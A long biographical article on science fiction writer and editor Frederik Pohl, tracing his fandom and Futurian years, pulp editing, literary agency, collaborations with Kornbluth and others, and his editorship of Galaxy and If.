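# Frederik Pohl: his career as science fiction fan, agent, editor and writer

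## Who was Frederik Pohl, and how did a teenage fan become an editor?

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer and editor whose career ran from the magazines of the 1930s to a blog he kept in his nineties. Readers mostly know him for two novels, *Gateway* (1977) and *The Space Merchants* (1953), the second written with his friend Cyril Kornbluth. He also edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If* through most of the 1960s. SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik* describes him and the British writer Brian Aldiss as the field's central men of letters for many years.

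Pohl started out in fandom, as did many of the people he later worked with. Fandom means the organised readers of science fiction, who form clubs, publish amateur magazines (fanzines) and hold conventions. It grew up around the pulps, cheap fiction magazines on rough paper that were the main market for American science fiction before the 1950s. In 1926 Hugo Gernsback started *Amazing Stories*, which made science fiction a separate line of business. The pulps printed readers' letters, and readers who wanted to keep arguing began writing to one another.

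Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, fandom's yearly gathering, vote on the Hugo Awards. Members of SFWA, the professional writers' association, vote on the Nebula Awards, and the association also names Grand Masters for a lifetime's work. Pohl was president of SFWA from 1974 to 1976 and became a Grand Master in 1993.

### Clubs and quarrels

Pohl discovered science fiction in 1928 and had started a discussion group at his grammar school by 1932, according to *Frederik Pohl* in Fancyclopedia, an online encyclopedia of fandom. In 1934, at fourteen, he joined the Brooklyn chapter of the Science Fiction League, where he edited and wrote for the club magazine, *The Brooklyn Reporter*, according to Library of America's *Frederik Pohl & C. M. Kornbluth*. Gernsback, by then the publisher of *Wonder Stories*, had created the League and ran it through the magazine, and chapters formed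 around the country. Pohl left school at seventeen. In Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Michael Page* (2020), Page, a scholar who wrote a book on Pohl, suggests he may have left because he had read the textbooks in the first week of term and classes were taking time from his writing and politics.

New York fans fought constantly, and one of their fights was about money. *Wonder Stories* printed a story by Donald Wollheim, an older fan, and never paid him. When Wollheim found other unpaid young writers and published their accounts, the League expelled him and several allies. Much of this comes from the first history of fandom, which Jack Speer, an Oklahoma fan, wrote in 1939 and Hansen (2019) reprints in *Challenging Moskowitz*. Speer admitted disliking Wollheim and wrote much of the history from memory, so it should be read with caution, but everyone involved was still around to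 contradict him. He repeats a joke that the League's Greater New York chapter consisted mainly of pseudonyms, half of them Frederik Pohl's.

The expelled fans regrouped in a club called the International Scientific Association, and Pohl edited its magazine, the *International Observer*. In October 1936 Pohl and other members of the New York branch took the train to Philadelphia to meet the fans there. In an interview with Jack Robins, who made the trip, Coker and Robins call the event the First Eastern Science Fiction Convention, its name in fan history. Speer describes it as a picnic that ended up in Philadelphia.

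### The Futurians

By the third of these eastern conventions, in Philadelphia on 30 October 1937, the Association had collapsed and its New York members wanted more from science fiction than company. Wollheim read out "Mutation or Death!", a speech by John Michel, whose stammer kept him from giving it himself. *Mutate or Die* (Guynes 2018) treats it as a call for revolution inside the genre. Michel wanted science fiction to "smash the status quo" and to work for a civilisation on "strictly scientific and humanistic lines" (quoted in Winter, *The Michelist Revolution*). A resolution then called on the convention to favour a scientific-socialist world state and to oppose militarism and "barbarism".

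It almost certainly failed. Winter writes that it passed by 20 votes to 12, but Speer counted eight for and twelve against, and he quotes Wollheim, who had argued for it, lamenting the "noble eight" and the "thoughtless twelve".

Sources disagree about when this circle became the Futurians. Library of America says that Pohl, Michel, Wollheim and Robert Lowndes founded the group in 1937. SF Encyclopedia's *Futurians* dates it from 1938 to 1945, and Fancyclopedia's *Futurian Science-Literary Society of New York* puts the start in September 1938, after the Greater New York chapter broke up. The best evidence is the diary of Isaac Asimov, then an unknown eighteen-year-old, who wrote on 18 September 1938 that he had attended the first meeting of the Futurians, in a hall that also served as a Communist Party headquarters. Tellers of Weird Tales' *Robert A.W. Lowndes (1916-1998)* (2013) lists the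 eleven people present. So the club dates from September 1938. The earlier year fits the alliance of the four men, who were already acting together at Philadelphia and later called themselves the Quadrumvirate.

Besides those four and Asimov, the members included Kornbluth, James Blish, Richard Wilson, David Kyle and the artist and writer Doris Baumgardt, who worked as Leslie Perri. Judith Merril and Damon Knight joined later. The group took its name from a British fanzine, *The Futurian*, and from 1939 several members shared a series of large apartments, partly out of solidarity and partly to afford the rent. Knight wrote the fullest account by an insider, *The Futurians* (1977), in which he counted ten novelists, five editors, four anthologists, two agents and a publisher among the members, some of them in several roles. He had moved from Oregon and joined during the apartment years, so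 for the 1930s he relied on what Wollheim, Lowndes and others told him.

The Futurians wanted to use science fiction for social criticism and political change, according to MIT's *Frederik Pohl* (1997). They rejected what they called the "Gernsback delusion", the belief that the stories existed to turn boys into scientists. Speer estimated that about half of fandom doubted the hobby needed any purpose beyond amusement. Others shared the Futurians' ideals but thought it absurd to expect a few dozen magazine readers to advance them.

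### Pohl the Young Communist

Pohl's politics were more definite than the group's. He joined the Young Communist League in 1936, drawn by its support for trade unions and its opposition to racial prejudice, Hitler and Mussolini, and became president of a branch in Flatbush, Brooklyn. Early in 1938 he edited two nine-page issues of a League magazine, *Flatbush Artery*, to which Michel contributed. Siclari recalls in *Flatbush Artery* that in 1989 the fan Milton Rothman still blamed his acquaintance with Pohl for his failure to get security clearance for nuclear research in the 1940s.

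Pohl also talked a few Futurians into joining, Vice reports. Speer writes that Wollheim was cheering for the Republican presidential candidate in July 1936 but was a Communist by November, after keeping company with Michel and Pohl. Pohl helped to organise the Committee for the Political Advancement of Science Fiction, which seems to have produced only two issues of a fanzine, *Science Fiction Advance*, and to have provoked a great deal of hostility. Opponents read its initials as "Communist Party's Agitators in Scienti-Fandom".

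The Futurians varied in how Communist they were. Wollheim later told Knight that they had been "Stalinists disguised as technocrats", technocracy being a movement of the day that wanted engineers to run the economy. But Lowndes was wary of preaching socialism for fear of scaring fans away, and Asimov said that he had never read Marx. Asimov recalled that his friends wanted to fight fascism through science fiction, which in those years one could hardly do without Marxist language. That seems a fair description of most of them, but Pohl went beyond using the language and held office in the League.

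Pohl left the League over the Hitler–Stalin pact of August 1939. The League had been calling for action against the aggressor, but it now told members to keep America out of an imperialist war. In his memoir, Pohl compared the change to "a kick in the gut" that ended a pleasant dream. He began missing meetings and soon stopped going.

### Barred from the first world convention

The first World Science Fiction Convention opened in New York on 2 July 1939, seven weeks before the pact, and about 200 people came. Its organisers, Sam Moskowitz, William Sykora and James Taurasi, led a rival group called New Fandom. Because of politics and old grudges, they refused entry to six Futurians: Pohl, Wollheim, Lowndes, Kornbluth, Michel and Jack Gillespie.

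According to Fancyclopedia's *Exclusion Act*, the organisers argued that Wollheim and his friends had caused trouble at a convention in Newark the year before and would do it again. The Futurians had their own grievance from Newark, where they had handed out pamphlets against Sykora's attempt to revive the old Association. Fanlore's *Timeline of the New Fandom-Futurians Feud* says that Kyle argued with Sykora about it, and that Sykora lost his temper and appointed a new committee for the world convention. To the Futurians this looked like theft, especially because fan legend credited Wollheim with first proposing a world convention.

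On the morning of the convention, the organisers found several hundred copies of a yellow pamphlet behind a radiator. It warned the audience to beware of dictatorship and to demand discussion. Wollheim truthfully said that he knew nothing about it, but they did not believe him. Half a century later, Kyle admitted in *Dave Kyle's Nycon 1 Reminiscence* that he had written, printed and hidden the pamphlet without telling his friends, and that he had got in because he kept quiet.

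Kyle's confession means the six were not responsible for the pamphlet, but the organisers' alarm still seems real, since they had seen pamphlets at Newark and now found another stack. Kyle says they also feared a Communist attempt to turn the convention political, and some of the men at the door did belong to the Young Communist League. But the organisers did not exclude every Futurian. Asimov also walked in, feeling ashamed of himself. Fanlore's *The Great Exclusion Act* adds personal resentment and a contest over who would lead fandom, and the list of excluded fans supports this, since it included all of the Quadrumvirate. The six and their friends held their own free convention, open to all fans. Moskowitz noted in his history of the period that he had some training as a boxer. Pohl later made fun of the whole business, writing that no CIA or KGB "ever wrestled so valiantly" as the two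 clubs had for science fiction.

### Two magazines at half a cent a word

Less than four months later, Pohl was a professional editor. He had little experience. *Amazing Stories* had printed his poem "Elegy to a Dead Satellite: Luna" in October 1937, under the name Elton V. Andrews, and he had been trying to sell his friends' stories as an agent. He asked the editor of *Marvel Science Stories* for work as an assistant. The editor had none, but had heard that Popular Publications, a large pulp house, was starting a cheap new line. On 25 October 1939 Pohl went to see Rogers Terrill there and left as editor of two magazines that did not yet exist, at ten dollars a week. He later credited the firm's eagerness to expand rather than his own talent, saying it would have hired Mothra. He was 19, a month short of his twentieth birthday, though the MIT biography gives his age as 21.

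*Astonishing Stories* began in February 1940 and *Super Science Stories* in March, and the two came out in alternate months. Harry Steeger, one of the owners, gave Pohl $405 for each issue of *Astonishing*: $275 for stories, $100 for black-and-white drawings and $30 for the cover. *Super Science* was sixteen pages longer and got $50 more. Pohl could offer half a cent a word, so $275 bought 55,000 words. John W. Campbell at *Astounding*, the leading magazine, paid a cent a word, plus a bonus for the readers' favourite story.

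Pohl stretched his budget by buying less fiction. He ran a long letter column, since letters cost nothing, and filled other pages with advertisements for Popular's magazines. He also reused pieces of old drawings. When an author's word count differed from the office's, the firm paid for the lower one, which saved forty or fifty dollars an issue.

At that rate, other magazines had already rejected most of what reached him. Two days after getting the job he went to Asimov's apartment to buy "Half-Breed", a story he had himself been trying to sell since June and which both *Amazing* and *Astounding* had turned down. Campbell did not like to run the same prolific authors in every issue, so Pohl was able to pick up some good stories by Robert Heinlein and L. Sprague de Camp. He suspected that Campbell had also found some of Heinlein's work too frank about sex, and one reader of Heinlein's "Let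 There Be Light" proposed renaming the magazine *Naughty Future Funnies*. Pohl also printed Blish's first published story and Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", which appeared under the title "Strange Playfellow".

He also bought stories from his friends, taking fifteen in the first year. Once, when he had a gap to fill and only $35 to spend, Kornbluth and Wilson took turns at the typewriter, another Futurian revised the result, and Pohl revised it again. The story, "Stepsons of Mars", appeared in April 1940 under the name "Ivar Towers". The group had other friendly editors in town as well. Seiffert (2024), in *Os Futurians e a produção da ficção científica nos Estados Unidos*, counts six pulps under Futurian control in the early 1940s.

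Pohl also bought his own work, always under other names. His first published story, "Before the Universe", came out in *Super Science* for July 1940. He had written it with Kornbluth, and they signed it S. D. Gottesman. The two also used Scott Mariner, and Paul Dennis Lavond was the name for various collaborations among Pohl, Kornbluth, Lowndes and Joseph Dockweiler, who wrote as Dirk Wylie. Pohl signed most of his solo stories James MacCreigh. He needed the income, because after he married Baumgardt in August 1940, his salary paid the rent and left almost nothing.

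The magazines sold well at first. Popular had wide distribution, *Astonishing* cost only ten cents, and Pohl paid his authors promptly, which some competitors did not. Steeger raised the budget a little to allow bonuses. Some of that money went to Ray Cummings, a veteran writer who came in person and would not sell for under a cent a word. Pohl wrote of Cummings's stories, "I hated them all, and bought them all." He also split a 27,000-word story into three parts for a bimonthly magazine, so readers waited five months for the ending. He said of himself, "I wasn't really a very good editor," but the magazine historian Mike Ashley thought the two magazines showed what a good editor could do with a poor budget. Both judgements hold up, since Pohl had an eye for writers but, at twenty, didn't know much about running a magazine.

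Popular doubled his pay to $20 a week around the end of 1940. In June 1941 he asked Steeger for more, ready to resign if refused. Steeger had complaints of his own, probably about sales, since Asimov heard that month that the magazines were doing badly. Pohl left the meeting without a job and said he was never sure whether he had quit or been fired. As editor, he had also paid himself for a couple of stories he hadn't written, and he now had to write them in a hurry. Alden Norton, an editor-in-chief at Popular, took over the two magazines and about seven months later asked Pohl back as his assistant at $35 a week, more than he had earned as editor. Pohl entered the army on 1 April 1943, as wartime paper shortages were closing both magazines, and served until November 1945, mainly as an Air Corps weatherman in Italy.

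## How did he work as an agent and a co-author?

When Pohl left the army in November 1945, he had no magazine to go back to. He found work in New York writing advertising copy and soon resumed his prewar sideline of selling other people's stories as a literary agent. An agent sends manuscripts to editors, negotiates the price, collects the payment and passes it on to the writer minus a commission, usually a tenth in those days.

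### The Dirk Wylie agency

Pohl first tried working as an agent in 1937. According to WNYC's *Fred Pohl*, he had discovered that writers earned almost nothing while agents made a living, though he didn't make a living as an agent himself until after the war. He told Truesdale (1977) in *Classic Frederik Pohl Interview* that he talked all the amateur writers he knew into giving him their stories, but most weren't very good and didn't sell. When Popular hired him in 1939, he handed the business to Lowndes because he thought the jobs of agent and editor were incompatible.

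Pohl's second attempt at working as an agent was more serious. After the war, Joseph Dockweiler, the Futurian who wrote as Dirk Wylie, set up the Dirk Wylie Literary Agency with him. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Wylie, Dirk*, a fatal illness forced Dockweiler to resign, and he died in 1949. Pohl continued to run the agency under his friend's name.

Pohl started as an agent at a good time, because book publishers were becoming interested in science fiction. Until then, a novel serialized in a magazine had rarely earned its author anything more. An agent who knew the writers could now offer their novels to book publishers, and Pohl knew nearly everyone. In 1947 he and the writer Lester del Rey enjoyed a convention in Philadelphia so much that they founded the Hydra Club, mainly for people with a professional connection to science fiction, and Pohl acted as the members' agent.

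Pohl's clients included Isaac Asimov, Fritz Leiber, Hal Clement, John Wyndham and Algis Budrys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frederik Pohl dies at 93; science fiction writer, editor and agent*. His biographer Michael Page adds two newcomers, James Gunn and Mack Reynolds. Late in life Pohl claimed that half the stories in the major magazines of the 1950s had come through his agency. That can only apply to the first years of the decade, and he had good reason to remember the agency favorably. But Jack Williamson, another client, also recalled it as having once been "almost a science fiction monopoly".

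Asimov gained the most from Pohl's work as an agent. He had been selling to magazines for a decade without publishing a book when Pohl helped him place his first novel, *Pebble in the Sky* (1950). Pohl also found a publisher for *I, Robot*, the collection that opens with "Robbie", a story Pohl had bought for *Super Science* ten years earlier. Asimov never had another agent, according to Military Wiki.

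Pohl offered his writers advances from his own pocket to get more stories out of them, as Vice's *Frederick Pohl* describes. This gave him more to show to editors, but it was risky for a small business. His commission was a tenth, so a hundred-dollar advance on a story that nobody bought wiped out his earnings from a thousand dollars of sales.

The agency failed around 1953, and by then some clients were having trouble getting paid. Gunn's papers at the University of Kansas include his letters to Pohl from this period. Page read them for his own research and told Middletown Public Library that they are fascinating, especially where Gunn tries to get Pohl to send him the money for his stories.

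Mark Rich, who published a biography of Cyril Kornbluth in 2010, makes the much graver charge in *The Events Leading Down to Biography* (2023) that Pohl put his own wants ahead of those of the people whose money he held. He says that Kornbluth wrote most of a novel to save Pohl from jail, and that Pohl used the proceeds in 1952 to repay some of his debts. Pohl, then almost ninety-one, protested on his blog and proposed to publish rebuttals. Rubin, who had given the biography five stars but also admired Pohl, wrote in *Frederik Pohl v. Mark Rich* (2010) that he could not decide whom to believe.

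Gunn's letters are strong evidence that Pohl owed his clients money. The threat of jail is less certain, because Rich relies on the word of two writers, Katherine MacLean and Phil Klass, for it. An agent who lends money to some clients while holding cheques for others can easily end up paying one writer with another's earnings, and that may be all that happened here. Gunn and Pohl later became friends and remained so for decades.

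Pohl may not have been sorry to stop being an agent. He told Truesdale that the job took a great deal of work and almost the same skills as writing, and was "not nearly as much fun". *Frederik Pohl, 1919-2013* (calimac, 2013) points out that his own fiction was starting to sell as the agency declined.

### Writing *The Space Merchants*

Rich is referring to *The Space Merchants*, a satire about a world run by advertising agencies. Pohl had written advertising copy for a mail-order publisher, and *Consumerism Run Amok* (2022) says he took up copywriting partly as research for the novel.

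Pohl wrote the first third of the book alone and showed it to H. L. Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*. Gold loved it and promised to run it as soon as his current serial ended, but Pohl was stuck. He took the manuscript to Kornbluth, who had come back to the New York area after some years in Chicago as a student and news writer. Kornbluth wrote the middle third by himself, and the two finished the book together. This is the usual version of the story, as James Palmer tells it in *Strange Horizons*.

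Rich doesn't accept it. In Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Mark Rich* (2020), he says that Pohl begged for the novel and that Kornbluth wrote it "almost solo". Pohl told Truesdale in 1977 that either of them could have written the same story. SF Encyclopedia's *Kornbluth, C M* takes a position in between, that Pohl at this stage was less fluent than Kornbluth at constructing a story. That seems the most likely explanation, since it accounts for why Pohl had a good opening but couldn't get any further. Kornbluth probably supplied some of the ideas as well. His story "The Marching Morons", which *Galaxy* had printed in April 1951, already has a crowded world of gullible consumers and a swindler who sells them trips to Venus.

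Around February 1952, when Gold had the finished draft, the authors learned that it was too short for the space he had set aside in the magazine. He wanted several thousand more words. They gave him three more chapters, and the expanded novel ran that summer as "Gravy Planet".

Many publishers turned the book down before Ian Ballantine bought it for his new firm, which published it in hardback and paperback at the same time in 1953. The book version left out the added chapters.

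### What happens in it

The narrator, Mitch Courtenay, is a "copysmith, star class" at the advertising firm of Fowler Schocken, which has obtained the rights to Venus through bribery. His job is to make people want to live there, although the planet is scorching and stormy. He believes that advertising made civilisation great, and he finds books without advertisements obscene.

He also thinks he is rich, and much of the comedy comes from what counts as wealth. He washes in salt water because even an executive can't afford fresh. His employer owns a Cadillac but has to pedal it. An expensive engagement ring is made of oak, and poorer people rent a step on a staircase to sleep on. Companies encourage the overcrowding because more people means more customers.

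Courtenay goes to Antarctica to confront a colleague who seems to be sabotaging the Venus project. Someone knocks him out, and he wakes on a transport bound for Costa Rica with a new identity and a labour contract. There he works for Chlorella, a food company whose workers slice meat from Chicken Little, a hundred-ton lump of living tissue. The canteen sells Crunchies on credit, and nobody gets out of debt. Crunchies make the workers crave a drink called Popsie, Popsie makes them crave Starr cigarettes, and the cigarettes make them hungry for more Crunchies.

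The only opposition is an underground movement, the Conservationists or "Consies", who want to stop industry from wrecking the planet. Courtenay has always regarded them as lunatics. He joins a cell to get back to New York, where he learns that his wife Kathy, a surgeon, and the colleague he had gone to confront are both Consies. They had kidnapped him partly to teach him how workers live and partly to protect him from a rival firm that was trying to kill him. Corporate murder is legal if the companies follow the rules. At the end Courtenay helps the Consies fill the only Venus rocket with their own people and leaves Earth with them.

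The novel's obvious target is advertising, but Booker Horror's *Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth* also describes the Consies as stand-ins for American Communists at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against them, and the public's hatred of the Consies as a parody of that campaign. Pohl, who had once been a Communist himself, later said that science fiction in those years may have been "the only truly free speech left in America".

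The magazine chapters of Pohl and Kornbluth's *The Space Merchants* continue the story to the landing on Venus, and Library of America reprints them as an alternate ending. Nobody on Venus needs an advertising man, so Courtenay talks his way on to a drilling crew, but he blacks out after a few minutes in the wind. He comes back with tiny silicate creatures in his skin, which feed on energy and give him an urge to walk into the ship's nuclear reactor. Once the colonists understand what the creatures want, they feed them the heat of the atmosphere, and Venus begins to cool. The ending is cheerful and gives the Consies the well-run world they had hoped for. Pohl ignored it in his 1984 sequel, *The Merchants' War*.

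### What critics made of it

Kornbluth told a symposium in 1957 that hundreds of people in advertising had thanked him and Pohl for telling the truth about their trade in the novel, according to a passage that Laz (2012) quotes in *The Space Merchants*. The book's great champion outside science fiction was the English novelist Kingsley Amis. In *New Maps of Hell*, his 1960 survey of the genre, Amis called Pohl "the most consistently able writer" modern science fiction had produced. He described Kornbluth as "prolific and competent", found "pure Pohl" in *The Space Merchants*, and blamed Kornbluth for closing scenes that he thought merely exciting enough.

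Amis was guessing, with little evidence, and Rich faults Pohl for not correcting him in public. Rich also believes that Amis had read only the magazine serial, because of his remark about the closing scenes. But the remark fits the book's closing scenes, which include an escape to Venus, just as well.

In *Michael Dirda on The Space Merchants*, written for the Library of America edition, Dirda compares the novel to a Preston Sturges film comedy, fast and lightly satirical, in which a smug hero gets what he deserves. He finds the construction loose and some of the humour dated, and he is uncomfortable with the treatment of women. Courtenay wants Kathy to give up surgery and keep house, and at one point hits her.

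Rich blames Pohl for this, arguing that he spoiled a more equal portrait when he cut the serial. The missing chapters give this argument some support, since in them Kathy is running the colony and has no time for her husband, who keeps getting in the way. But nobody knows which of the two men wrote those chapters, so we can't use them to tell which man held which view of women.

### Three more novels with Kornbluth

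Pohl and Kornbluth wrote three more science fiction novels together. *Search the Sky* (1954) begins on Halsey's Planet, one of many human colonies that rarely hear from one another. Nicoll explains that the hero, Ross, senses that the population is slowly dying out, but his neighbours refuse to see it. The episodic plot takes Ross through a series of absurd societies. SF Encyclopedia describes the book as enjoyable, while Rich calls it worse than lacklustre.

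In *Gladiator-at-Law* (1955), people in decaying suburbs watch gladiator fights staged to keep them quiet. One of the main characters designs the shows on punch cards and previews them as little figures of light. According to the MIT biography, this helps him avoid thinking about the people who will die. The novel is sillier than *The Space Merchants* but includes some sharp observations about housing.

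*Wolfbane* ran in *Galaxy* in 1957 and came out as a book in 1959. Aliens drag the Earth out of its orbit and harvest people as components for a vast computer. It is the strangest and most ambitious of the four. Rich attributes everything after the opening to Kornbluth.

The two also wrote three novels that were not science fiction: *A Town Is Drowning* (1955), *Presidential Year* (1956) and *Sorority House* (1956), the last under the name Jordan Park.

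### Kornbluth's death and "The Meeting"

Kornbluth died before *Wolfbane* came out as a book. During the war he was repairing guns well behind the lines when the army offered him a place on a college programme for future officers. He accepted, but the army abolished the programme and he ended up in the infantry, carrying a heavy machine gun through the Battle of the Bulge. Pohl (2009) says in *Cyril* that Kornbluth came home with a Bronze Star and severe hypertension. In the mid-1950s a doctor told him to give up alcohol, cigarettes and spices and to take a drug for his blood pressure. The drug made him slow and dull, and he went back to his old habits.

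On 21 March 1958 Kornbluth was due to meet Robert Mills in New York. Mills edited *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, where Kornbluth had begun to work as an assistant. After shovelling the snow from his drive in Levittown, Kornbluth ran for the train and died of a heart attack on the platform, aged 34.

New stories under both names continued to appear for four years, and in the early 1970s Pohl wrote several more from what Kornbluth had left. The best known, "The Meeting", appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in November 1972 and won a Hugo Award. In it, a father attends a parents' evening at a school for disabled children while he tries to decide whether to let surgeons put another boy's brain into his son's body. Both writers knew something of such schools. Kornbluth had a child with special needs, as Sallis (2010) mentions in *Books*, and by 1977 Pohl was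 a trustee of a school for handicapped children.

It is unclear how much of "The Meeting" is Pohl's. SF Encyclopedia says that he wrote it from Kornbluth's ideas, while Palmer says that he finished it. Rich objects that Kornbluth's last agent, Harry Altshuler, had already been offering magazines a story called "The Meeting", one of a group of very short pieces that Kornbluth considered complete. Rich thinks Pohl pasted these together, "perhaps added to them", and called the results collaborations. If so, Kornbluth deserves more credit than he usually gets, but the shared title doesn't show how closely the printed story follows his.

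Pohl also revised two novels that Kornbluth had written alone, *Not This August* in 1981 and *The Syndic* in 1982. Rich regards all of this as exploitation. Page, who has studied Pohl rather than Kornbluth, thinks the friendship was deep and volatile, like many that begin in youth. Rich relies on letters, in which he found that the relationship had broken down completely several times. The two views are easier to reconcile than the tone of Rich and Page suggests.

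### Ten novels with Jack Williamson

Pohl's longest partnership, with Jack Williamson, was much calmer. Williamson was a New Mexico writer eleven years his senior. They met in 1939, when Williamson spent several hours in a café with Pohl and other Futurians whom the world convention had just turned away. They trained together at the army's weather school, and Pohl later became Williamson's agent. In the early 1950s they began writing together as a way out of Williamson's writer's block.

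They started with three adventures for younger readers, *Undersea Quest* (1954), *Undersea Fleet* (1955) and *Undersea City* (1958). Next came the three Starchild novels, *The Reefs of Space* (1964), *Starchild* (1965) and *Rogue Star* (1969). All three were first serialized in *If*, which Pohl was editing, so he was again buying his own work, but now under his own name. *Farthest Star* (1975) and *Wall Around a Star* (1983) are about Cuckoo, an immense artificial habitat in space. The last two novels stand alone. *Land's End* (1988) sets the survivors of a cosmic disaster against a godlike alien, and *The Singers of Time* (1991), which SF Encyclopedia praises highly, mixes old-fashioned space adventure with modern physics.

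These books are adventure stories, enjoyable for their strange places and the science behind them, with little of the social satire that Pohl wrote with Kornbluth. Pohl told Truesdale that he admired colourful space adventure but didn't know how to write it, so he relied on Williamson, who did. Kornbluth had been much like Pohl, but Williamson disagreed with him about politics and wrote nothing like him. Together, Pohl said, he and Williamson got "something neither one of us could have written".

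### Del Rey and Clarke

A difference in method could also ruin a book. *Galaxy* had announced a contest for the best new novel, and by 1955 Gold had a room in his apartment lined with boxes of entries but had not found a winner. Pohl read quite a few for him and thought they were awful. Gold then asked if he could give the prize to *Gladiator-at-Law*, under a pen name. Pohl refused, but he went home to Red Bank, New Jersey, to talk to Lester del Rey, who had come for a weekend eight months earlier and was still staying there.

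Pohl and del Rey wrote *Preferred Risk*, a satire on the insurance industry, and Gold ran it from June to September 1955 as the prize-winning novel of one "Edson McCann". Readers could not have known that Gold had asked two professionals for the book. Pohl hated the result. Del Rey planned everything in advance and wrote in bursts, and Pohl could do neither. He believed either of them would have written a good novel from it alone.

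His last collaboration of this kind came more than fifty years later. Arthur C. Clarke, the author of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had begun a novel about a young Sri Lankan who finds a short proof of Fermat's last theorem, but could not finish it. Pohl, who was 88, completed it as *The Last Theorem* (2008). SF Encyclopedia considers it relatively weak. Pohl's wife, Elizabeth Anne Hull, told Vice that there hadn't been a single copy of the book at that year's world convention.

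## How did he edit Galaxy and If, and what did he publish?

Pohl returned to editing in 1953, the year his agency failed. He edited *Star Science Fiction*, a series of anthologies, for Ballantine, the publisher of *The Space Merchants*. The series published new stories at a time when most anthologies reprinted old ones. According to the blurb for his memoir, which Margins reproduces, the series pioneered the idea.

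### Taking over from Gold

H. L. Gold had edited *Galaxy* since 1950 from his New York apartment, which he rarely left because he was agoraphobic. He worked with his writers mostly by telephone, demanded repeated rewrites and was notorious for changing what they sent him. In 1959 Robert Guinn, who printed and owned *Galaxy*, bought the magazine *If* and made Gold its editor too. The two magazines came out in alternate months.

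Gold was not well, and towards the end of the 1950s Pohl began to help him. SF Encyclopedia calls Pohl Gold's assistant editor. At times Pohl did the whole job, from writing the editorials to dealing with the printer, while the magazine still named Gold as editor. In 1960 Gold was badly hurt in a taxi accident and was never able to resume work. By early 1961 Pohl was running both Galaxy and If.

The printed credits changed more slowly. A blogger's *Magazine Review* of the May 1961 *If* names Pohl as managing editor, and Galactic Journey, a blog that reviews old magazines as if they had just come out, says *Galaxy* first gave him that title in June. Histories usually count his editorship from the November 1961 *If* and the December *Galaxy*, the first issues without Gold's name. But the December issue of *Galaxy* (1961) still lists Pohl as "Managing Editor", with only the publisher above him.

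This is why reference works give different dates for when he started. The 1959 date includes his unlisted work for Gold, the 1960 date is based on the accident, and the 1961 date is based on the mastheads. The best date seems to be 1961, because Gold was still in charge until the accident, even in months when Pohl did all the work.

### Paying three cents on a budget of one and a half

When Gold launched *Galaxy*, he paid writers three cents a word, while most of its competitors paid one. By the late 1950s the boom in science fiction magazines was over, and distributors had little interest in titles that sold so few copies. In 1959 Guinn raised the price from 35 to 50 cents, cut the schedule from twelve issues a year to six thicker ones, and halved the basic rate to a cent and a half a word. These changes saved him more than $12,000 a year, so he could afford the drop in circulation from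 about 90,000 to about 80,000 within two years.

Pohl asked Guinn to go back to three cents, and Guinn refused. So Pohl bought some stories for less than the standard rate and used what he saved to pay three cents to the writers he most wanted.

Suppose an issue holds 80,000 words and the editor can spend an average of a cent and a half a word, or $1,200. If he fills 60,000 words at one cent, he spends $600 and has another $600 to buy 20,000 words at three cents. He then pays the old top rate for a quarter of the magazine, and the average is still a cent and a half. Twenty thousand words is enough for a long novella, or for an instalment of a serial by a writer readers will buy the magazine for.

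But the other three quarters have to be readable. According to Galactic Journey, Pohl searched the slush pile of unsolicited manuscripts for old stories that "happen not to be awful". He had plenty of practice, having filled two magazines in 1940 largely with stories other editors had rejected. The blog counts the June 1961 *Galaxy* as the plan's first success and rates all but one of its stories excellent.

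Guinn eventually gave in and raised the rate. It is safer to say that Pohl stopped the decline in circulation than that the better stories increased it, as is usually claimed. If they did, the gain didn't last. In the mid-1960s *Galaxy* sold between 73,000 and 78,000 copies an issue, slightly fewer than when Pohl took over, though from December 1964 it also cost ten cents more.

The sums were small. In a 1979 remark that the publisher Baen quotes, Pohl estimated that he had paid his contributors a total of about a quarter of a million dollars in thirty years of editing magazines and anthologies. Some of the saving showed in the magazines' production. SF Encyclopedia's *If* describes both magazines in the 1960s as poorly printed, scruffily illustrated and often badly cut and bound.

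### What he printed in *Galaxy*

Money was only one reason writers came back. Gold's editing had driven some of them away, and Pohl knew nearly everyone from his years as an agent. But according to SF Encyclopedia's *Galaxy Science Fiction*, Pohl was as well known for changing titles indiscriminately as Gold had been for tampering with the stories.

Pohl made an unusual offer to Robert Silverberg, who had been turning out competent but forgettable science fiction at great speed. He told Silverberg to write whatever he liked and promised to buy almost all of it. With a sale nearly certain, Silverberg could take more care and more risks. Much of his best work of the decade went to *Galaxy*, including "Hawksbill Station" and "Nightwings".

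Pohl also printed more fantasy than Gold had, and made regulars of Jack Vance and Cordwainer Smith. He said he wanted to "cover the full spectrum of science fiction", whereas Gold had run a specialist magazine. He gave the example of Frank Herbert's "Do I Wake or Dream?", which he was sure Gold would have turned down. Gold had hoped to attract people who didn't normally read science fiction, but Pohl's chatty editorials assumed the reader knew the field. In 1965 he hired Algis Budrys, a former client of his agency, to review books, and Budrys became one of the most respected critics in science fiction.

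Pohl liked Vance's *The Dragon Masters* enough to order far more art for it than usual. In the story, humans and dragon-like aliens are at war, and each side has bred its prisoners into fighting animals. *Frederik Pohl Remembers Jack Vance* quotes Pohl's own account of asking for a portrait of each of the dozen or so breeds. Jack Gaughan's drawings immediately made his name in the field.

By SF Encyclopedia's lists, eleven of the stories and novels that Pohl ran in *Galaxy* and *If* won Hugo Awards:

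| Issue | Magazine | Work |
|---|---|---|
| August 1962 | *Galaxy* | Jack Vance, *The Dragon Masters* |
| June–August 1963 | *Galaxy* | Clifford Simak, "Here Gather the Stars" (as a book, *Way Station*) |
| October 1964 | *Galaxy* | Gordon Dickson, "Soldier, Ask Not" |
| December 1965 | *Galaxy* | Harlan Ellison, "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman" |
| December 1965–April 1966 | *If* | Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* |
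| April 1966 | *Galaxy* | Jack Vance, "The Last Castle" |
| October 1966 | *If* | Larry Niven, "Neutron Star" |
| March 1967 | *If* | Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" |
| June 1968 | *Galaxy* | Harlan Ellison, "The Beast That Shouted Love at the Heart of the World" |
| September 1968 | *Galaxy* | Robert Silverberg, "Nightwings" |
| December 1968 | *Galaxy* | Poul Anderson, "The Sharing of Flesh" |

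### *If*, at a cent a word

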